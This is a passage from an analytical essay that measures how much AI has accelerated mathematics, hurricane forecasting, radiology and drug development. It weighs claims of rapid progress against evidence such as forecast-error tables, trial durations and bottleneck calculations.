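They argue that a famous problem used to be hard because the field lacked some idea. Whoever solved it had to find the idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until it reached textbooks and other subjects. The solution was therefore a reliable sign of new understanding. A company that solves the problem with vast computing power and rushes to announce the result gets the solution without the process that made it valuable. Students also lose the problems they would have learned from. More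 than 7,000 people signed within a week.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on results they have not fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages that no one person has mastered. Nguyen works for one of the companies the medallists were criticising, but the example is sound. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal, but says it is odd to blame machines for producing papers efficiently when universities and journals have spent decades rewarding the number of papers. He also questions the assumption that AI will master proofs but never help with understanding.

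Mathematicians have so far had mixed success in understanding AI's results. They quickly grasped the Jacobian counterexample and learned from it that they had approached the problem the wrong way, according to the Greek paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, which draws on a Guardian report. A month later, AI made enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, grids of plus and minus ones with a special symmetry, but left no clue to how it had done so. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof that nobody had managed to combine, but at first sight thought the full Riemann proof was completely different. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of it.

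The medallists are therefore right that a solution no longer guarantees understanding, but they have less evidence for the stronger claim that fast solutions will destroy understanding. Human researchers reused the unit distance method within a week, faster than they absorb most human ideas.

### Reading and absorbing the results

AI has not sped up the reading of papers, and there are far more to read. arXiv received 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, up from 26,646 a year earlier. Submissions took eight years to double from 2016, but the latest doubling took two. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each author to two papers a month because its volunteer moderators cannot keep up, according to The Insider (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says he now needs AI to pick out the good papers from each day's new ones.

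Lean relieves only part of this pressure. It can confirm that a theorem is true, but a referee also has to judge whether the theorem is new, whether it matters and whether the authors have credited earlier work. Most papers are still written in ordinary prose. A computer's certificate does not explain anything, and reading Alpöge's 17 million lines at 400 an hour would take 21 working years. Mathematicians will instead look for a much shorter argument inside the long one. Keating wonders whether their field will become like particle physics, where hundreds of people work together to interpret one result.

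Some have begun to reorganise around this bottleneck. Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in which teams would use AI to work on open problems for 40 hours. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the students and their critics agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead, including one whose 1963 proof fills more than 250 journal pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes the new format, in which selected teams spend 40 hours on the mathematics and then two months revising and writing it up with mentors. Even if AI did the 40 hours of mathematics instantly, the project would be less than 3% shorter.

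The Clay Mathematics Institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Its president, Martin Bridson, concedes that these rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided how to apply them to Alpöge. Under the current rules, a proof that took six weeks to find and a day to check could not win the prize before late 2028.

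## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters, unlike mathematicians, have an agreed measure of how far their field advances in a year. They have compared their predictions with the actual weather every day for decades, so an improvement due to AI can be converted into equivalent years, the time the field would have needed to make it at its old pace. In 2025 an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of Atlantic hurricanes three days ahead as accurately as the leading physics-based model did two days ahead. At the old pace, that improvement would have taken about ten years.

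### A day per decade

Forecasters often express progress as gains in lead time, which is how far in advance a forecast is made. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) reported in a Nature review that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of lead time per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks also gained about a day in a decade. The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US agency that issues official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, measures the distance between a storm's predicted and actual position. Its *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* gives an average error of 291 km for two-day forecasts in the 1990s and 285 km for three-day forecasts in the 2000s.

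The pace has varied. The same table implies a gain of only about seven hours between the 1970s and the 1980s. From the 2000s to 2020–2024, the gain was about 18 hours per decade, or slightly more after allowing for the weakest storms, which are harder to predict and are included only in the recent averages. Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, suspected that progress had slowed or even stopped. But the NHC's track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, the season before it brought AI models into its operations (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*).

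### What the AI models inherited

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. It starts from the current temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each box and solves the equations that govern how they change, which takes a supercomputer hours.

An AI model starts from the same kind of data but does not solve the equations. During training, it repeatedly predicts the weather a few hours ahead from past conditions, and the training program adjusts it to reduce the errors. To make a forecast, it predicts the next few hours from today's weather, then uses that prediction to predict the few hours after that, and so on. DeepMind's model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's own chips.

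The training data come mostly from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made the most widely used one, ERA5, by combining old observations with its physics-based model. Nobody measured the wind above every part of the Pacific in 1985, so the physics model filled the gaps. To teach its model about storms, DeepMind added records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). ("Tropical cyclone" is the general term for hurricanes, typhoons and weaker storms of the same kind.)

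Meteorologists had also settled how to score a forecast. The NHC uses a measure called skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical method that uses a storm's current movement and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. For three-day Atlantic forecasts, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average error of 544 km for the baseline and 158 km for the official forecast, a skill of 71%. Erratic storms raise both errors, so skill partly accounts for how hard a season's storms were to predict.

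Weather agencies could try AI models without giving up their physics-based ones. ECMWF runs its AI model alongside its physics model, from the same starting conditions, whereas mill owners had to scrap working line shafts to get the full benefit of electric motors. According to ECMWF (2025), an AI forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one.

### From first models to daily use

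*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) names FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast among the systems that showed how accurate AI forecasting could be. The chipmaker Nvidia and its partners released the FourCastNet paper in February 2022. Huawei followed with Pangu-Weather that November and DeepMind with GraphCast in December.

ECMWF then built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Its archive of AIFS forecasts begins in February 2024. The model went into routine operation on 25 February 2025, three years after the FourCastNet paper and 26 months after the GraphCast paper. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts with slightly different conditions that shows how uncertain the outlook is.

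DeepMind released an experimental cyclone model on 12 June 2025. The NHC began using AI models in operations in late June, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That was 40 months after the FourCastNet paper but only about two weeks after DeepMind's release. The two weeks don't include the preparation, because the NHC had worked with DeepMind on the model and spent 2024 and 2025 testing AI tools. DeepMind's paper about the model appeared in Nature in August 2026, more than a year after forecasters started using the model.

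ECMWF adopted AI forecasting three years after FourCastNet, and the NHC a little over three years after it. That is close to the two years that 4G networks took to reach the average country, and the reason is similar. The agencies already had the observations, computers and trained staff they needed.

### Ten equivalent years

DeepMind tested its model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind extent were as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this one-day gain to about a decade of progress, which matches the field's earlier pace of one day per decade.

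The NHC's figures show how the model performed on storms it forecast in real time. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's average error three days ahead was 123 km, compared with 190 km for ECMWF's physics-based model, whose error two days ahead was 121 km. In a separate comparison, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's method predicted the location of 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did.

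The lead time gained depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The table shows how much DeepMind's model gained in 2025 over ECMWF's physics model and over the NHC's official forecast, which combines many models with human judgement. The hours are interpolated from the errors in Cangialosi and colleagues' report, and the equivalent years assume the old pace of one day of lead time gained per decade.

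| Storm tracks in 2025 | Gain over ECMWF's physics model | Gain over the official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, three days ahead | 23 hours (10 years) | 9 hours (4 years) |
| Atlantic, five days ahead | 1 hour (less than 1 year) | none |
| Eastern Pacific, three days ahead | 38 hours (16 years) | 15 hours (6 years) |
| Eastern Pacific, five days ahead | 34 hours (14 years) | 17 hours (7 years) |

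The NHC was already using AI models for part of the season, so the last column probably understates how much those models added to the older methods. The samples are also small. The five-day figures are based on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them successive forecasts of the same few storms.

The old pace is also uncertain. At the rate since the 2000s, 18 hours per decade, a one-day gain equals about 13 years of progress instead of ten.

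The saying is about the rate of progress, so the gain has to be spread over the roughly 3.3 years between the FourCastNet paper and the NHC's first operational use of AI. If the older methods kept their usual pace, they gained 3.3 equivalent years in that time, and AI added ten. The field therefore made about 13 years' progress in 3.3 years, or four equivalent years per calendar year. The other gains in the table give ratios from about one to six. Crediting the whole ten-year gain to 2025 alone would give a ratio of 11.

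All of these are far below 52. For a week to bring a year's progress, forecasts would have to gain 5.2 days of lead time every year.

### The 2026 season

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) compares track forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's errors were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days. Based on the NHC's average errors for 2020 to 2024, a 30% cut makes a five-day Atlantic forecast about as accurate as a four-day one, and gains about a day and a half in the eastern Pacific. At its best lead time, the model was some 10 to 15 equivalent years ahead of the official forecast.

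Together, the 2025 and 2026 seasons show that DeepMind's model has kept a large lead over the official forecast, but they are only weak evidence that the lead is growing. The 2026 result looks like a large advance when compared with the Atlantic in 2025, where the model had no lead at five days. The Pacific is probably the better comparison, because it had a record number of hurricanes in 2026, while the Atlantic did not have its first until October. In the Pacific, the model's errors in 2025 were already 27% lower than the official forecast's at four days and 22% lower at five. However, the NHC now relies more on DeepMind's model, and an equal lead over a better official forecast would still be progress.

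### One jump or many

DeepMind calls its result a "step change". Whether more will follow depends partly on how much newer versions improve. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes substantially better rain forecasts and somewhat better forecasts for the upper atmosphere. These gains are useful but much smaller than another decade's progress.

AI models predict a hurricane's path better than its strength. The path depends on air currents thousands of kilometres wide, which the models capture well. Strength depends on processes in a core that may be only tens of kilometres across, which a coarse reanalysis blurs. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks better than its physics model but did worse on strength than a simple forecast based on past storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts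 with a simple AI correction*, describe AI models' persistent tendency to forecast storms that are too weak.

In tests on 2025 storms, the correction in *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) cut the error in the ECMWF model's forecasts of storm strength to about a third of its previous size. The paper reports that the corrected model is competitive with the best operational forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead. That is a large gain for one model, but it brings ECMWF level with the best forecasts rather than improving on them.

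DeepMind's model avoids much of this bias because it was trained partly on records of past storms' strength, but it leads less consistently on strength than on track. In the Atlantic in 2025, its three-day strength error matched the official forecast's. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 23% higher than the official forecast's, and the best physics-based hurricane models also beat it for forecasts 60 or more hours ahead. In 2026 it was again about level with the official forecast. Chalumeau and colleagues found remaining weaknesses in its predictions of strength and in its ensemble's estimates of uncertainty.

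In a modest example of compounding progress, outside researchers are already building on the model, which DeepMind made freely available in August 2026. *TC-Next* (Wang and Chen, 2026) combined the model's weather forecasts with satellite images. For storms in the western Pacific in 2025, it predicted strength up to 24 hours ahead with a lower average error than DeepMind's own system.

Improvements compound more strongly in physics models, because each new forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, which ECMWF makes by combining its previous short-term forecast with about 60 million observations. A better model therefore produces a better starting point for its next forecast. AIFS takes its starting conditions from the physics model, so its own improvements do not feed back in this way. According to ArcaMax, the hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross says that DeepMind's model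 and most other AI models also rely on the European estimate, and he considers using AI for this step the next frontier. Until someone develops AI that can do this, AI forecasts will depend on the physics models they outperform, and an agency that switched off its physics model to save money would also lose the starting point for its AI forecasts.

The atmosphere also limits forecasting, because small errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is useless, however good the model. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that nobody could predict the details of the weather more than about two weeks ahead. Useful forecasts now reach about ten days, so progress at 5.2 days a year would reach that limit within a year. Hurricane track forecasts may be further from their limit. Zhou and Toth (2022), in *TC track prediction revisited*, answered Landsea and Cangialosi's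 doubts with a new analysis and concluded that the prospects for better track forecasts remained good.

### What forecasters still decide

A better model does not by itself give the public a better forecast. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error of the official three-day storm track forecast was only 5% lower than in the previous five years. That added about three hours of lead time, compared with the seven that the old pace of improvement would have added. In the eastern Pacific, the error fell by 32%. Storms there were also easier to predict, but after a rough adjustment for this, the gain was still about 16 hours of lead time.

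One reason for the difference is that forecasters had to learn when to trust the new models. Meteorologists interviewed for KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) were uneasy about relying on a model without knowing why it was right or wrong. Trust still grew quickly. In October 2025 the NHC relied largely on DeepMind's model when it predicted that Hurricane Melissa, then Category 1, would reach Category 5, the highest. The storm did so before it struck Jamaica.

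A year later, as Hurricane Isaias formed, physics-based models projected a track towards southeastern Louisiana. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters followed DeepMind's model from their first advisory and predicted a Category 2 hurricane. Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2.

Forecasters also decide how quickly to revise a forecast. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its predictions jumped back and forth between runs. The NHC gradually moved its forecast east. James Franklin, a former branch chief there, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The NHC accepts some loss of accuracy for this consistency because officials cannot order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and order it again.

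Some of the NHC's procedures also delay the benefit. The cone on its maps, which shows where a storm's centre will probably go, is wide enough to contain two thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. The circles that form the cone shrank by at most 8% for 2026. Even if official errors suddenly fell by a third, the cone would take five seasons to show the full improvement.

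## Radiology and drug development

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, but a doctor may need years to learn whether a scan missed a cancer or a drug slows a disease, and better software does not shorten that wait by itself. In radiology, AI programs now read some images as well as specialists do, but reading images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. In drug development, AI has cut years from the laboratory work but very little from the trials that follow. Even if discovery took no time, a typical new drug would take 11.5 years to develop, down from 16.

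### Hinton's prediction

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). In a longer version of the quotation in The New Republic, he added that it might take ten years, a period that has now passed, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

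The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction, about what AI would be able to do, has partly come true. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* ("AI will not replace radiologists, but it will drastically change their work") describes tools that interpret certain images as well as qualified radiologists, and sometimes better. The advice depended on hospitals then needing fewer radiologists, but they have needed more.

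The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $571,000 and says demand for them is growing fast.

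Hospitals also lack people to operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, counts about 2,920 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of that size would normally have. Employers there made about one hire for every four job postings in the past year. Software that reads scans faster does not help patients who are still waiting to be scanned.

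Training a radiologist in the United States takes at least five years after medical school, so a student who avoided radiology on Hinton's advice in 2016 would otherwise be working as a radiologist today. The New Republic's contributor, a doctor in training, knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most medical images together, which would make radiologists much more efficient.

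### Cleared products and daily use

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to El Espectador. For most such devices, the maker has to show only that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA usually decides within months and seldom asks for proof that patients live longer or recover faster. Regulation has therefore delayed these products far less than it delays new drugs.

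Radiologists have adopted AI products more slowly than companies have launched them. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists said they used AI in their work. Among members of the European Society of Radiology who answered its surveys, the share rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024. These figures may overstate use, because people interested in AI are more likely to answer and a radiologist who uses one program once a week counts as a user.

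Insurance records suggest that intensity of use was much lower. A 2023 study of US claims since 2018 found only two AI procedures that doctors had billed more than 10,000 times, one of them a test for eye disease. Claims leave out programs that hospitals use without charging for them, but they show that few products had become a routine, paid part of care.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

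Most radiology AI products detect only one or a few problems on one type of image. At the Mayo Clinic, the radiologist Theodora Potretzke helped to develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image, but it does not work on lung images. A radiologist who checks a chest scan for a blood clot is also expected to notice a tumour, a broken rib or a misplaced tube. A hospital would have to buy, connect and maintain dozens of narrow programs to cover all of this.

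Programs also tend to do worse at hospitals that did not supply their training images. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested how often it ranked an X-ray showing pneumonia above one that did not, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The program did so 93% of the time on new images from the same two institutions but only 82% of the time on images from Indiana.

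Zech's team found a likely reason. A similar program could tell almost perfectly which institution an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. That clue didn't help with images from Indiana. A careful hospital will therefore test a program on its own patients before using it, and perhaps again when it buys new scanners.

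Legal responsibility limits how much time AI saves. The radiologist who signs a report is usually responsible for its mistakes, even if a program suggested them, and so has good reason to look at every image. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University told El Espectador that even an AI more reliable than an expert will make some errors that people would not. The radiologist has to find those rare errors among many correct results.

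European law also requires a radiologist to effectively supervise diagnostic AI, which may not make clinical decisions alone, says Ángel Morales, who coordinates the AI commission of Spain's radiology society, in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* ("AI has not finished off radiologists"). Some exceptions have been possible in practice, as in 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a program that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

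Payment also affects adoption. American insurers generally pay a set fee for interpreting a scan, so a program adds a cost but no income unless it lets the radiologist read more scans. When insurers do pay for software, it can spread quickly even if it does not help patients. Around 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying extra for software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). By 2008 radiologists were using it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 mammograms read with such software to 130,000 read without it and found no improvement in accuracy.

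Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job, which includes advising other doctors, supervising scans, performing procedures such as biopsies, and teaching. Radiologists observed at hospitals in Vancouver spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. By the bottleneck formula, a program that interpreted every image instantly would make a radiologist 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as productive. If the Mayo Clinic's radiologists divide their time in the same way, the clinic would still need 256 of its present 400 for the same workload, close to the roughly 258 it had in 2016.

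AI may even add to radiologists' work. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish radiology society, told Xataka that AI had improved the quality of images and often increased demand for radiologists' reports. His colleague Álvaro Palazón said that AI currently creates more work than it removes. On chest X-rays, for example, it often mistakes a nipple for a possible tumour, and each false alarm may lead to another test.

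### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that AI can improve radiology comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers assigned 105,934 women either to this method or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas.

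Earlier results had shown that screening with AI found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and cut radiologists' readings by 44%. But finding more cancers is not always better, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the final round. A method that catches dangerous tumours earlier should leave fewer of these.

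*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the result in The Lancet in January. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026), or about 82 women compared with 93. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so ecancer goes too far in stating that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI method was not appreciably worse, and it passed that test.

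Other results favoured AI more clearly. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly received an all-clear, according to epocrates. Jessie Gommers told AJMC that the results could justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workload, freeing them for other tasks and perhaps shortening waiting times.

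The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and the full results took almost five years. Much of that time was unavoidable, because an interval cancer appears only when a tumour has grown enough for someone to notice it. Meanwhile the software kept changing, so a hospital that buys a screening program today almost always has to choose between the newest version and one with evidence from a long trial.

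### The stages of drug development

Drug companies face the same kind of wait several times in a row. They first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They improve the molecule until they have a candidate, which they test in cells and animals. They then run three phases of trials in people, and a regulator reviews the results.

The table shows typical figures for each stage. The figures for the laboratory stages come from a 2010 analysis by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The rest come from a 2021 report by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, on trials between 2011 and 2020.

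| Stage | Main purpose | Typical duration | Share that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | find a target and a suitable molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Preclinical tests | check safety in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 | check safety and dose in a few people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | look for signs that the drug works in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | confirm the benefit in many patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
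| Regulator's review | decide whether to approve the drug | 1.3 years | 91% |

The stages take 16 years in total, including 10.5 for trials and review. Multiplying the last four percentages gives 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter trials reaches the market. Phase 2, the first serious test of whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, has the lowest pass rate.

### What AI has shortened

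AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, greatly sped up one laboratory step by predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which help chemists design molecules that fit them. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2022 scientists had determined about 190,000 shapes in half a century and were adding around 14,000 a year. That July, DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, whose shapes would have taken about 14,000 years to determine by experiment at that rate.

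Those 14,000 equivalent years did not make drug development thousands of times faster. Many of the predictions are less reliable than an experiment, and a protein's shape was rarely what held a project up. Derek Lowe, a chemist at the drug company Novartis, made this point in 2022 and argued that drug projects mostly fail because companies choose the wrong target or the drug turns out to be toxic in people.

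The drug rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a better test of what AI can do for a whole project. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. Insilico's software identified a protein, TNIK, that nobody had linked to the disease, and then designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (2026) gives the usual time as three to five years.

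Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the company's average time from starting a project to naming a drug candidate as 13 months. The company had named nine candidates in the year to late August (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) describes a 12-week phase 2 trial of rentosertib in 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals, which followed a first safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on a placebo. Specialists consider a change of about 80 millilitres noticeable to patients. But each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety.

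The first patient in the phase 3 trial received the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and follow each for 52 weeks, because it measures how much lung capacity patients lose in a year. Its leader, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial "under favorable conditions". Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021, so the project would take 10 to 11 years from target to approval. That would be about one and a half times as fast as the typical 16 years.

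AI-designed molecules may also fail less often. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90% of them passed phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, about 40% passed, a normal rate according to the analysis. The pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing safe molecules that the body absorbs well, but not yet at choosing targets that matter in the disease. The samples were small, however. Only ten of the molecules had completed phase 2, and with four successes in ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

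### Whether any AI-designed drug has been approved

IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for the drug industry, concluded in October 2026 that the FDA had not yet fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 drugs up to 9 October, but not rentosertib or zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that newspapers have called AI-designed. Zasocitinib's developer, Takeda, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. In phase 3 trials of the pill, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks.

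Zasocitinib shows how hard it is to say what counts as an AI-designed drug. Its developers began around 2016 with a target that other companies were already pursuing, and they relied on a physics-based method of calculating how tightly a molecule will bind. If the FDA approves the drug on schedule, development will have taken about 11 years.

The same question arises for lirafugratinib, which the FDA approved on 23 September 2026 for a cancer of the bile ducts. According to *Discovery of lirafugratinib (RLY-4008), a highly selective irreversible small-molecule inhibitor of FGFR2*, the drug's designers simulated how two very similar proteins move and found a difference that let them block one and largely spare the other. Relay Therapeutics, which originated the drug, describes its platform as a combination of machine learning and such simulations. People who count any drug designed with heavy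 use of computers can call lirafugratinib the first. In the published account, however, the crucial step came from simulation, not from a program that learned from data.

AI has also helped find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved that use in May 2022. The project was quick because doctors already knew the pill's safety record and because COVID patients recovered or died within weeks.

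The number of new drugs approved each year has hardly changed so far. At the pace of the first nine months, the FDA would approve about 60 novel drugs in 2026, compared with 50 in 2024. If drug development made a year's progress every week, the FDA would approve about 2,600 a year. Nearly all the drugs approved this year entered development long before generative AI, so any effect of today's models on approvals should appear mostly in the 2030s.

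### What instant discovery would be worth

If AI cut the 4.5 years of discovery to zero, the whole process would still take 11.5 years instead of 16. Discovery is 28% of the total, so the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.28) = 1.39. To fit a year's progress into a week, the process would have to take about 16 weeks, less than a third of the time each rentosertib patient will spend in the phase 3 trial.

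Higher success rates would produce more successful drugs from the same effort, though each would take just as long to reach patients. Suppose a company works on one drug at a time. Each drug that enters trials has already taken 5.5 years in the laboratory, and it spends an average of only 4.8 more in trials because most drugs fail before the end. That makes 10.3 years of work per drug. About 12.7 drugs enter trials for each one approved, so an approved drug takes about 131 years of project work.

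| Assumption | Years for a successful drug | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Years of work per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical figures | 16 | 7.9 | 131 |
| Discovery takes no time | 11.5 | 7.9 | 73 |
| Also, 85% pass phase 1 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 57 |
| Also, 40% pass phase 2 | 11.5 | 17.8 | 43 |
| Discovery takes no time and no drug fails | 11.5 | 100 | 11.5 |

With instant discovery and the success rates from the 2024 analysis, the same amount of work would produce three times as many drugs. If no drug ever failed, it would produce 11 times as many. The calculation leaves out the supply of patients and projects that fail in the laboratory, which AI should also make cheaper. Companies could start far more projects if candidates cost almost nothing, but they would compete for the same hospitals and volunteers.

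Some of the remaining time goes to regulatory review and gaps between trial phases rather than to biology. In August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug, 40 days after its maker applied, according to BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026). The drug was reviewed under a special programme for drugs the FDA considers a national priority. If every review were as fast, the 11.5 years would fall to about 10.3. The agency has also started two trials whose results it receives as they come in, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026), which could shorten the gaps between phases.

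### The "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100. He called this the "compressed 21st century", and expected it to include cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. The 5 to 10 years would begin only once millions of copies of AI systems better than Nobel laureates in most fields were running. His prediction implies a ratio of about ten to one, well below the 52 to one implied by equating a week with a year.

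Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology. These are mainly broad tools, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Many could have come sooner. Scientists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool. He infers that talent, more than data, limited the rate of such discoveries, and that millions of expert AIs could increase that rate at least tenfold. He does not expect much more than that, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

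He also has an answer for people who point to slow trials. Trials are slow, he argues, largely because most drugs barely work, and a drug with a large effect can prove itself quickly. The statistics support him on the number of patients. A common rule of thumb is

patients needed per group ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

where δ is the drug's average effect and σ is how much patients vary. A drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients, so hospitals can recruit them sooner. But the formula does not shorten the time over which doctors have to observe each patient. A drug twice as good as rentosertib might need 80 patients instead of 320, but a trial of yearly decline would still follow them for a year.

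COVID-19 vaccines are his strongest example. In January 2020 Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, building on years of research into related viruses. The FDA authorised the vaccine that December. The rest of the process had taken 11 months, about 17 times as fast as the typical 16 years. Governments had paid billions of dollars so that companies could overlap the phases and manufacture doses before knowing whether they worked. The virus was also spreading so widely that enough volunteers fell ill within months to show the difference between vaccine and placebo. Few diseases offer those conditions. Alzheimer's disease, for example, develops over a decade or more before symptoms appear, so a prevention trial has to run for years.

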